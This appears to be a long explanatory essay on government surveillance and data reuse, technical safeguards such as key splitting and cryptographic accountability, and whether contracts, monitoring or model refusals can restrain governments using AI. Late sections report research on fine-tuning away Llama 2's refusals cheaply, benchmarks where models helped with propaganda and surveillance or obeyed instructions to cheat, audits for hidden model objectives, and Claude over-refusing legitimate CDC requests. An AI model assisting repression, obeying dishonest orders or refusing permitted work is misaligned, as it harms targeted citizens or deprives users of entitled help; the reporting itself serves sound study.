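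The government has also added Social Security data to SAVE, a system for checking whether immigrants qualify for benefits, so that states can use it to check voters' citizenship. By January 2026 states had checked about 49.5 million registered voters, and SAVE had flagged about 10,000 of them, or 0.02 percent, as possible non-citizens. Some were citizens, because Social Security's records on naturalised people are often out of date. Removing non-citizens from voter rolls is a legitimate aim, but a state that removes people without checking each match will also disenfranchise some citizens.

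### Licence-plate cameras that search for people

A town that installs Flock's cameras to find stolen cars can share its data with police forces across the country. In May 2025 an officer in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion, including cameras in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Police records later showed that officers had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

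The digital-rights group EFF examined logs of 12 million Flock searches that more than 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that over 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests. Some of these searches may have concerned real crimes, but officers often gave a reason as vague as "protest", so an auditor couldn't tell which ones did. The news site 404 Media separately found more than 4,000 searches that local police made for immigration enforcement, some of them as favours to federal agents who had no Flock contract.

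Flock can also add new uses to cameras already on the street. Its software recognises features such as roof racks and bumper stickers as well as number plates. Bondank-Harmon (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance*, imagines a driver on her way to a peaceful protest whose pro-immigration sticker triggers an alert. A council that approved number-plate readers may never have discussed whether police should use them to search for political slogans.

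States and cities have stopped some of this reuse. Illinois bans its police from sharing licence plate data for immigration or abortion cases, but in August 2025 state officials found that Flock had given federal border agents access to Illinois data. The company paused its federal pilot programmes. Austin had already let its contract with Flock lapse. Evanston, near Chicago, cancelled its contract, and covered the cameras with plastic bags when Flock put them back up without permission.

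Courts have given opponents less help. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Norfolk, Virginia, could run its network of about 170 cameras without warrants, because the cameras did not record enough of a driver's movements for their use to count as a search. The ruling leaves open whether a much denser network would require a warrant.

The local objections succeeded partly because a council can end a contract with one vote, without waiting for Congress or a court. They also had unusually broad support. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), reporter Sam Biddle calls the backlash against Flock nonpartisan and sees in it a possible coalition for privacy. But ending one town's contract leaves cameras in place in neighboring towns that the same drivers pass through.

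### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not apply when an agency buys similar data from a broker, because anyone else could buy it. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, told The Intercept's podcast that buying the data is "a way to sidestep warrant requirements".

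The original purpose can have little to do with surveillance. Muslim Pro is an app that tells people when to pray and which way to face. In 2020 *Vice* reported that the app, which had been downloaded 98 million times, had sent users' locations to a broker whose customers included US military contractors. The company promised to stop sharing the data, but users had no way to recover what brokers had already sold.

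In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models to analyze Americans' data. A model could search location records bought in bulk for everyone who visited both a union office and a protest, without any judicial approval.

In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not take up the bill. Montana passed its own ban in 2025, which applies to state and local police but not the FBI. Section 702 searches raise the same question of whether the government needs a warrant to examine data it already has.

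### Facial recognition at Budapest Pride

Hungary's police had used facial recognition since 2015 for criminal investigations and missing persons cases, according to Michigan Public's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to ban LGBTQ+ public events* (2025). They could use it for petty offences only if the offence could lead to custody. Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY* reports that in March 2025 parliament took one day to extend its use to all petty offences, including jaywalking. The legal text published in Magyar Közlöny, the official gazette, rewrites one paragraph and deletes a few words from a heading.

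The same law let police ban Pride marches on child protection grounds and made taking part in a banned march a petty offence. Biometric Update puts the maximum fine at €550. Officers could therefore photograph a crowd and have the state's forensic institute compare the faces with its existing register of official photographs, using software Hungary already had.

Police banned Budapest Pride that June, and Hungary's Supreme Court upheld every ban that organisers challenged, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Hungary 2025*. In September, police banned a gathering for World Animal Day because its organiser had close ties to the organisers of Pécs Pride, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026).

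People marched anyway, with estimates for Budapest ranging from 250,000 to the organisers' figure of more than 350,000, which would make it the largest Pride in Hungary's history. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that observers saw facial recognition vans at both marches. The police did not intervene, but they did pursue organisers, and Budapest's mayor became a criminal suspect. The threat of identification is much weaker when a crowd is too large to punish, a protection that a march of 200 people in a small town would not have had.

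### What the EU AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act has, since February 2025, banned police from using *real-time remote biometric identification* in public places. This means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces, without significant delay. A country can authorise it by law for three purposes, and only when strictly necessary:

- searching for particular missing people or victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
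- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry at least four years in prison.

A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The Act does not cover national security. It also does not ban police from identifying people in older footage, but it treats this as high-risk and subject to further rules.

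Attending a banned march falls far outside these exceptions, so the legality of Hungary's system depends on whether it works in real time. EDRi's *Legal analysis* argues that it does. The main reason, according to Liberties, is that the police can send new images straight to the forensic institute's system for automatic comparison. The Act's definition of real time includes short delays, so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Hungary could answer that officers who upload photographs the next day are analysing old images. That defence might well succeed, and marchers could then still be fined after the event.

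More than 40 organisations asked the European Commission, which enforces EU law, to investigate. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called on Hungary to let the Budapest march go ahead. But a year later, ECNL wrote that the use of facial recognition "remains unchallenged". The Commission had been more active on the 2021 child protection law, which it took to the EU's Court of Justice in 2022. In April 2026, ten months after the march, the court found that the law's restriction on showing homosexuality to minors breached EU law. According to TASZ (2026), a Hungarian civil liberties group, the judgment removed the substance of the ban on marches, because the ban relied on that restriction.

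### After Orbán's defeat

Péter Magyar's new government has the votes to repeal the ban on marches and the facial recognition rule, but both were still in force in June 2026. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől* (2026) reports that six organisations asked the government to withdraw them. The police allowed Pride that month, but marchers were depending on the new government's restraint because the law still gave police a basis for harassing them.

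On 13 October parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ content from the child protection law. *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (Robson, 2026) adds that prosecutors had dropped the proceedings against Pride organisers. Neither that article nor Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) mentions a repeal of the facial recognition rule, and Meduza notes that campaigners wanted a review of other Orbán-era provisions. The rule covers every petty offence, so lifting the ban on marches would not by itself end it. A new government has many laws to repair, so a few months' delay does not suggest bad intentions. But it has little reason to hurry, because police find the tool useful and the people who feared it most can now march.

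### The case for sharing data

Supporters of data sharing point out that separate databases make fraud easy. American agencies reported about $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 financial year, including honest errors. When Congress gave the Treasury temporary access to Social Security's full list of deaths, the Treasury stopped or recovered $31 million in payments to dead people in five months. Few people would want the two agencies to stop sharing data.

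Cameras also help police solve serious crimes. In December 2025, police hunting the man who had shot students at Brown University used Flock cameras to trace his rental car. Much of the data sharing is also lawful, as the rulings on tax and Medicaid data confirm. Trump had promised voters stricter immigration enforcement, and a government that ignored information it could legally use would have to explain why to the voters who elected it.

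These are good arguments for particular uses, but they don't justify general access. The Treasury needed to know only whether someone had died, and Congress had approved that use in advance for three years. Police tracing a murderer's car need to search for one vehicle, which doesn't require letting thousands of agencies search for any reason they enter. Collecting and sharing less data can often preserve most of the benefit. Approval by a legislature is still no guarantee against misuse, since Congress also approved the release of census names.

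Repurposing data can also damage the programme it was collected for. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, estimates that undocumented immigrants paid $96.7 billion in American taxes in 2022. Many of them filed returns because they believed the IRS would keep their addresses confidential, and some will now have good reason to stop filing.

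## How much protection can be built into surveillance systems?

The IRS could give immigrants' addresses to ICE because its staff could read them and only the law restricted sharing them. Technical safeguards are meant to make such legal limits harder to break. Deleting data, encrypting it and splitting the keys all limit what an official can do, and are listed here roughly from strongest to weakest. Logs and cryptographic proofs are weaker still because they mainly make misuse harder to hide.

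### Data that nobody keeps

New Hampshire law requires police to delete a number-plate record within three minutes unless the plate matches a wanted vehicle. Flock's cameras keep records for 30 days by default. Both systems can detect a stolen car as it drives past, but only the 30-day records would let an official look up who parked outside a union office a week earlier.

Deletion works even when the courts side with the government. In 2016 an American grand jury demanded records from Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The demand was broad, but for the one account it could find, Signal could hand over only the dates the user had joined and last connected, because it had no other records.

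Deleting data this quickly prevents investigators from searching past records. Police hunting the Brown University gunman didn't know which car to look for until after the shooting, and a three-minute rule would probably have erased the records they needed to trace it. A legislature has to decide how much lost evidence of this kind it will accept.

Deletion also has limits. It doesn't remove copies that an agency has already shared, and a summary written by a language model can remain after the messages it summarises are deleted. Outsiders find deletion hard to verify because nobody can inspect a file that is supposed to be gone. Whoever runs the system can usually switch deletion off by changing a setting, but the change applies only to data collected from then on.

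### Encryption and the British order to Apple

With *end-to-end encryption*, only the users' devices hold the keys, so the company that carries or stores the data can't read it. This blocks the cheapest kind of mass surveillance, in which a government collects everyone's messages from a few companies and has a language model read them all. To read encrypted messages, the government must hack phones, as the Polish agents did with Pegasus, which costs far more per person.

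Encryption usually doesn't hide who contacted whom or when. It also does nothing about surveillance in public. Barez, Friend and colleagues point out in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that encryption can't protect people from a camera the government forces them to have.

A recent British case shows that a government can take encryption away. Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys to most iCloud data on the user's devices. In January 2025 the British government secretly gave Apple a *technical capability notice*, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. The government dropped that notice after months of talks with the Trump administration, then issued a second one covering only British users, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*.

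Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain in February 2025. On its support page, Apple lists ten kinds of data that these users cannot protect with it, including photos, notes and device backups. Passwords, health records, iMessage and FaceTime are still end-to-end encrypted.

Apple could not turn the setting off for people who already had it on. They will have to turn it off themselves to keep using iCloud, but Apple had not set a deadline by 19 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

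That day the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, which ministers had refused to admit for almost two years. The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful and will hear that question in the first half of 2027, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). Apple's first legal challenge failed in October 2025 because of what the tribunal called a "change in circumstances", and it brought another in 2026, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*.

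The government's case is reasonable but incomplete. A spokesperson told Martin that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and that elected governments should make such decisions rather than "the boardrooms of technology companies". Apple is unelected, and its support for privacy is partly commercial. But police officers have to visit a house to search it, which limits how many they can search. If Apple holds the keys to millions of accounts, the number the government can read depends mainly on what the law allows and whether officials obey it.

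### Access features that obeyed the wrong people

A system that gives police built-in access to communications must also keep everyone else out. One in Greece failed to do that in 2004 and 2005, long before the Predator affair. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed what happened in *The Athens Affair* (2007).

Vodafone's Greek network ran on Ericsson equipment. A software update had installed a feature for court-ordered wiretaps, although Vodafone had not bought the companion program meant to handle police requests. In August 2004, intruders installed software that switched the feature on. For about seven months, the feature copied the calls of roughly 100 people to prepaid phones. The targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers.

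The companion program would have kept a record of each wiretap. Without it, the network could copy calls and leave no record that Vodafone's staff would see. In January 2005, the intruders updated their software, and the update stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated the complaints and found the software. Vodafone removed it before the police could use it to trace the listeners. In 2015, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked at the US embassy, but no court has convicted anyone of the tapping.

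A 1994 law requires American phone companies to build a wiretap capability into their networks. In 2024 American officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had broken into at least nine telecoms companies. The hackers took call records of more than a million people, many of them around Washington, and targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the election campaign. They also copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance. A list of tapped numbers could show a foreign spy agency which of its agents the FBI had found.

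As far as the public knows, Salt Typhoon got in through ordinary weaknesses such as badly maintained routers, so the wiretap systems made the break-in more valuable but did not cause it. In Athens, the intruders used the interception feature itself to listen to calls. In both cases the law required a warrant, but the systems did not enforce that requirement. A government that ignored it could have used them just as easily. In December 2024 American security officials advised the public to use encrypted messaging, although the FBI had spent years asking companies for a way around the encryption.

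### Splitting the key among several holders

A government that insists on access to surveillance data can build part of the legal limit on that access into the system by encrypting the data and dividing the key among several people, so that none of them can unlock the data alone. The standard method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979).

Suppose that the key is the number 7 and that any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The designer picks a curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*², and gives each holder one point on it:

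(1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31), (5, 42)

Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, so any three holders can work out where it crosses the axis. The first three holders would calculate the key as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two holders can't find the key, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both their points. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps only remainders, so that two points give no information about the key.

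Now suppose that each holder has a 20 percent chance of being captured. If the five are independent, the chance that at least three fall is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

Splitting the key has cut the risk from 20 percent to about 6 percent. But if one leader appoints all five holders and they fall together, the risk is 20 percent again, exactly as if one person held the whole key. The leader doesn't need all five:

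| Holders who fall together | Chance that the lock fails |
|---|---|
| None; all five are independent | 5.8% |
| Two, with the other three independent | 10.4% |
| Three or more | 20% |

Splitting a key among five institutions and requiring three of them to unlock a system weakens protection if each institution is more likely than not to be captured. If each has a 60 percent chance of capture, the lock fails 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a single key holder. This calculation assumes that the institutions are independent, and it is of little use if they are not.

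The United States nearly adopted a split-key system whose keyholders had very little independence. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while letting the government decrypt them with a warrant. Each chip's key would be divided between two agencies, so police would need both halves. But the chosen agencies, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury, both answered to the president. Few people bought the chip, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the part that gave the government access.

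Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, five heads of federal agencies would probably be closer to one holder than to five, because the president could fire them all. A better group might include a judge with life tenure, a state attorney general from the other party and someone chosen by the opposition in Congress, since no one person could remove all three.

Agents can mislead even honest keyholders who hear only the agency's side, as they misled the Polish judges. The damage depends on how much the key unlocks. If three signatures unlock one person's records, one deception exposes only that person, but if they unlock the whole database, the holders can't restore the protection once someone has copied it. A split key also protects only encrypted data, and an agency that controls the cables or cameras can make a second copy before encryption.

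### Logs that outsiders can check

A *tamper-evident log* makes it hard to erase the record of a search, but doesn't prevent the search itself. Each entry contains a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the text of the previous entry. If an official changes one word in an old entry, that entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. The official could recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change, so someone outside the agency has to keep a recent one for comparison.

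Public logs of this kind already help protect the web. Browsers use digital certificates to confirm that a site is genuine, so a spy with a false certificate can impersonate a bank or an email service. In 2015 Google found in logs of these certificates that the security company Symantec had issued some for google.com without permission. Google could search the logs for its own name, and because it makes the Chrome browser, it could threaten to stop accepting Symantec's certificates. Someone under secret surveillance cannot search for their own name in this way and has no similar power over whoever is watching them.

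Preserving a log perfectly also doesn't help if its entries are uninformative or missing. "Protest" was recorded as a reason for searching Flock's cameras, which explains little, and agents who used the FBI's filter probably recorded no reason. The agency that runs a system can also stop writing entries. An outsider would notice if the entries stopped entirely, but probably not if 1 percent of searches were missing.

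Barez and colleagues want AI systems to add an entry to a protected log every time a model produces a result, and to include proof that the model followed the rules. They list this as an unsolved research problem, partly because existing audit tools are "brittle".

### Proving that secret orders follow the rules

Publishing a full log of surveillance would warn suspects, but keeping it secret forces the public to rely on officials' assurances. Cryptography offers a partial solution. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system designed for American criminal investigations in which a judge orders a company such as Google to hand over a user's data. Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016. Courts often keep these orders secret and forbid the company to tell the user, and judges sometimes forget to lift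 the secrecy when it is due to end.

In the proposed system, everyone involved posts entries to a public ledger that nobody can edit:

1. The judge signs an order and posts a *commitment* to it. This works like a sealed envelope, because outsiders can't read the order but the judge can't later replace it with a different one. The judge also posts the date when the secrecy ends.
2. The police send their request to the company and post a commitment of their own. With it they post a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces any reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that the request names the same email address as the judge's order.
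3. The company checks the judge's signature and the police entry, then supplies the data. It posts a proof that it sent only what the order allowed.
4. From time to time, the courts calculate national totals without showing one another their own figures.

The last step adds up the judges' figures without revealing them. Suppose one judge has issued 7 orders and another has issued 3. The first splits 7 into three random-looking pieces, 12, −9 and 4, and sends one to each of three courts. The second splits 3 into −5, 6 and 2 and does the same. Each court adds the two pieces it received, giving 7, −3 and 6. These sum to 10, the correct total, but no court has seen either judge's figure. The researchers' version divides each figure among the twelve regional appeals courts, and the figures stay secret unless all twelve are compromised.

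They tested the design with made-up data on one powerful computer. Once the pieces had arrived, adding up figures from 1,000 judges, slightly more than the whole federal judiciary, took less than 20 seconds. Harder questions, such as how many courts had issued more than ten orders for Google data, took tens of minutes in the larger tests. Those times are easily short enough for a court that publishes statistics once or twice a year. Police would need between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create a proof. Each proof was 287 bytes long, about the size of two short sentences, and took about a third of a second at most to check, even when it hid which of 1,000 recent orders the police were relying on.

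The system would stop some real crimes. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 and accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A forger would have no genuine signature to show the company and no matching entry from a judge on the ledger.

The ledger would not catch police and a company who agreed to break the rules together, because they could simply leave their actions off it. Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone can't ensure the ledger records what actually happened. They rely on a judge to notice missing entries when the data is used as evidence at a trial. That is a fair answer for criminal cases, but intelligence agencies often collect data that never reaches a courtroom, and a government that wants to embarrass a rival can leak it.

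The proofs also show only that a request matches a court order, not that the judge should have issued the order. Poland's anti-corruption bureau could have produced valid proofs for its surveillance of Krzysztof Brejza if its request matched what the court had approved.

Setting up the proof system also requires trust. Its creators must destroy the random numbers used in the setup, since anyone who kept them could "prove" false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court and reputable bodies from other branches generate the numbers together, so that one honest participant would be enough to prevent such false proofs. As with the split key, this arrangement helps only if at least one participant really is independent.

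They think the method could also cover the secret surveillance court. Goldwasser, one of the team, had explored that idea earlier with Park in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*. Section 702 would be harder to cover because it involves no individual orders to match. A proof could still show that a supervisor had approved each search for an American beforehand, but only for activities that the agency had recognised as searches.

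### Structured transparency

These tools are part of a broader approach called *structured transparency*, which means designing a system to give only an agreed answer, and only to agreed people. For example, a sniffer dog at an airport tells the guards whether a suitcase contains explosives without showing them the owner's clothes. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, sets out this approach and argues that societies often treat privacy and useful information as a trade-off when better design could provide more of both.

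The researchers divide the task into five parts. *Input privacy* means that the system can use data without anyone seeing it, as when the courts add up their pieces. *Output privacy* means that people can't work out the data from the answer. A national total can fail this test if it rises from 10 to 11 when one judge joins, because everyone then knows what the new judge did. *Input verification* checks that the data is genuine, and *output verification* checks that the system did the agreed calculation. *Flow governance* determines who can change the arrangement.

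The cryptography is strongest on input privacy and output verification, but for surveillance, flow governance matters most, and it depends mainly on institutions. Suppose software reads every citizen's messages and reports only bomb plots. If officials can change the target from bomb plots to labor strikes, they have a tool for political surveillance, even though all the privacy technology still works as designed.

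In 2021, Apple announced software that would compare photos bound for iCloud with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. The design used a form of split key, so Apple would see nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Apple also promised to use a fingerprint only if child-safety groups in at least two countries had supplied it, so that no single government could add other images, such as a picture of a protest banner. Critics answered that a government could order Apple to use a different list. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

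### The prototype the NSA passed over

Barez and colleagues write that governments' AI systems "almost never ship with safeguards enabled by default". They also say that hardly anyone has measured how often safeguards are used, so "almost never" is an impression. In at least one well-known case, an agency had a design with safeguards and chose a different one.

In the late 1990s, a small NSA team that included Bill Binney and Ed Loomis built ThinThread, which used patterns of contact to decide which communications to keep. In tests, it traced contacts into the United States and collected more Americans' communications than other systems did. So Binney added a feature that kept Americans' communications encrypted until a court issued a warrant, according to an account quoted in emptywheel's *NSA Twice Chose to Forgo Privacy Protections in Domestic Data Mining Programs* (2011).

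The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, chose a larger project called Trailblazer over ThinThread. The agencies' lawyers feared that ThinThread would not work on a global scale and would take in too much American data, according to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). The worry about American data has some force, because encrypting a message after collecting it doesn't answer an objection to collecting it.

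Most of the case for ThinThread comes from people who built or championed it. They were at least partly right about the waste. Government Executive's *A Whistleblowing Precedent* (2011) reports that in 2004 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully exploit the available intelligence. But according to emptywheel's *NSA Managers Modified or Supressed Studies on ThinThread and Trailblazer*, privacy was apparently not a significant part of that review, so there is no good public evidence on how well the encryption would have worked.

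The NSA stopped developing ThinThread three weeks before the attacks of September 2001. Within days of the attacks, by Loomis's account in a Cato Institute article, managers ordered engineers to build parts of ThinThread into what became the warrantless surveillance programme, without the software that protected Americans. If Loomis is right, the safeguard was a separate component, so the agency could leave it out and keep the useful parts without asking anyone outside for permission.

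### Can a lawless government order the safeguards removed?

This history supports the objection that technical safeguards work only when they are unnecessary. A government that obeys the law doesn't need cryptography to restrain it, and one that breaks the law can order engineers to remove the cryptography.

The objection would be decisive if a leader could remove a safeguard instantly, secretly and alone. How close a leader can come to that depends on the safeguard:

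| Safeguard | Who can remove it | Would outsiders notice? | Is older data still safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The agency or company that runs the system | Often not | Yes, if no copies remain |
| End-to-end encryption | The company that makes the software | Yes, if users lose a feature; perhaps not, if an update secretly weakens it | Mostly, while users keep the only keys |
| Split key | Enough holders, or engineers who redesign the system | Only if someone talks | No, if the holders release the key |
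| Tamper-evident log | The agency that writes the entries | Yes, if entries stop; probably not, if a few are missing | A log doesn't protect the data |
| Public proofs | Courts, police and companies that stop posting | Yes, if they stop completely | A proof doesn't protect the data |

*Removal takes time.* Apple needed only weeks to withdraw ADP from new British users, but people who already had it could still use it 21 months later. A delay that long would outlast a presidential election campaign, giving courts and voters a chance to act before the government can read the data.

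*Removing a protection can leave traces.* *The Washington Post* revealed the secret British notice in February 2025, about a month after the government issued it, and millions of users could see that the ADP setting had gone. Every secret American programme described earlier stayed hidden for much longer. In Weingast's model, a visible removal, like a leak, makes resistance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In Britain there was publicity and a court case, but new users there can't turn ADP on.

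Removing a safeguard takes engineers, who can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. This part of the argument will probably hold up least well over time. The intruders in Athens had to write thousands of lines of code for specialised equipment that few people understood. A government with capable AI could give much of that work to the AI, unless the AI refused, and would then need fewer willing people to remove the safeguard.

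Limits on how long data is kept offer some protection even after a government abolishes them, because abolishing a limit doesn't restore deleted records. A government that takes over a camera network with ten years of records can find out on its first day who has attended opposition meetings over the past decade. If the network deletes records after 30 days, the government starts with only one month of history. It can abolish the limit immediately, but it will need almost ten more years to build up a decade of records. This protection works even if every official after the change of government is dishonest, as long as earlier officials actually deleted the records.

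A lawless government may also find it easier to bypass a safeguard than to remove it, by buying location data from a broker or building a separate system. Encryption on phones doesn't protect people from a new network of street cameras, and a public ledger of court orders won't show a database that the police never told a court about.

A safeguard's location therefore matters almost as much as how it works. The company that provides encryption on a citizen's phone can lose customers, and researchers around the world examine its software. Inside an intelligence agency's data centre, the same encryption depends on employees who may go to prison for describing it. To get similar protection there, a legislature would have to give some of the keys and a live copy of the log to people the agency can't dismiss.

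## Can limits inside AI models and contracts hold against a government?

A private company that supplies a government with AI is an outsider. The government can't dismiss it but can buy from someone else. The company can try to limit what the government does with the model by putting terms in the contract, such as a ban on mass surveillance, by monitoring use and cutting off forbidden uses, or by training the model to refuse them.

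A contract term helps only if the company finds out about a breach and is willing to confront a powerful customer over it. Monitoring for breaches requires access that a spy agency is reluctant to give. Refusals by the model don't depend on monitoring, so they can work even inside a sealed military network, but the model has to identify the request as wrong.

Anthropic uses all three methods on the commercial version of its model, Claude. It sells a different version, Claude Gov, to national security agencies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the monitoring software on Claude Gov scores the risk of each request but can't block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. The company couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, so its ban on mass surveillance was a "purely contractual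 limit".

Monitoring doesn't have to be very accurate to catch surveillance on a mass scale. Suppose a monitor detects only one forbidden request in 1,000. An official who looks up a single rival will almost certainly go undetected, but a programme that makes one request about each of 300 million people will trigger about 300,000 alerts. *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point in defence of imperfect safeguards. But the argument assumes that each request looks like surveillance. If an agency asks a model to summarise one email, the request looks harmless, and the model has no information about the billion others the agency is sending.

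### Training AI to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and colleagues, proposes a general rule that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law. The paper warns of "AI henchmen", agents that carry out their boss's orders whether or not the orders are legal, without the fear of prison that may restrain a human henchman. It also argues that the law could give AI agents duties without giving them any rights.

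They think the case for law-following AI agents is strongest in government, because punishing officials afterwards is unreliable. Officials have legal immunity for much of what they do, and a president can pardon people who followed an illegal order. If a government used only law-following agents, that would restore some of the protection lost when software replaces people who might have refused such orders.

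The proposal also partly answers the complaint that AI companies impose their own values on everyone else. Legislatures and courts make the law, so a model that follows the law defers to them rather than to its developer.

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups includes law-following AI among several measures. Developers and governments would agree on rules for official use, including a ban on AI helping anyone seize power. Outside auditors would check models for hidden loyalties. Armies would buy AI from several independent suppliers so that no single company could control the whole force.

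Some evidence suggests that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, then challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the team that failed could only send the model prompts. An army that wants to rule out hidden loyalties should therefore ask for more than the ability to send prompts, but companies guard their models' inner workings as trade secrets.

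### Whose law, and which year's?

An AI model trained to follow the law has to rely on someone's interpretation of it. A model that accepted official legal opinions would have helped with the warrantless wiretapping programme from its start in 2001, because government lawyers had approved it. If the model had relied on its own interpretation, it might have refused, as Jack Goldsmith did over part of the programme in 2004. But a private company would then have secretly overruled the Justice Department through its training choices.

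One compromise is for the model to refuse only clearly illegal orders, such as an order to ignore a court ruling, and otherwise to ask for a named official's written approval. That would have helped against the crudest abuses but settled little about the FBI's filters or purchased location data, because the law on those was disputed.

A legislature can also change the law, as Hungary's did before the banned Budapest Pride march of 2025. A law-following system would probably have matched the marchers' faces, unless its designers had told it to put European law first. The proposal therefore protects a country much better against a coup, which is illegal almost by definition, than against a government that changes the law first. A company's contract terms don't have this weakness because they can forbid legal surveillance, which is also why they lead to conflict with governments.

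### Do models refuse to help with repression?

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey et al., 2025) tested whether AI models would help with surveillance, censorship, propaganda, political manipulation and similar abuses, using 585 requests set in 34 countries. Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, gave harmful help with as many as 97 to 98 percent of requests in the categories where it did worst, which included propaganda and political manipulation. Models were especially likely to comply with requests about places such as Latin America, the United States or Britain.

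Nils Köbis and colleagues compared models directly with people in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). Participants who stood to earn money from a die roll told either a person or a model how to report the result. When told to cheat as much as possible, fewer than half of the human agents obeyed, but most of the models usually did. Lying about dice is very different from arresting protesters, but the result suggests that software may not refuse orders as often as the staff it replaces.

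Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may refuse more. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, says Claude should not help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately. But the tests may overstate how often models would refuse in practice, because they mostly state the harmful purpose openly, whereas an intelligence agency could describe the same work as counter-terrorism.

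Models that refuse too often also cause problems. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Judge Rita Lin wrote in her order that she saw no sign in the record of malice or a dissatisfied customer. The Pentagon's lawyers nevertheless cited the incident repeatedly a year later as a reason for distrust.

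Training a model to refuse harmful requests can't restrain a government that has its own copy. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had released openly, to stop refusing. With less than $200 and a single graphics processor, they cut its refusals to about 1 percent of harmful requests. A state could do the same to today's open models, which are much more capable. Cheap open models can already read messages in bulk, so refusals mainly protect against harder work that only the leading companies' models can do.

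### The Pentagon demands "all lawful uses"

The best evidence on whether a supplier's limits can survive a government's opposition comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could select a target and fire without a person deciding. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 an agreement worth up to $200 million, without treating these terms as a security problem.

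That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

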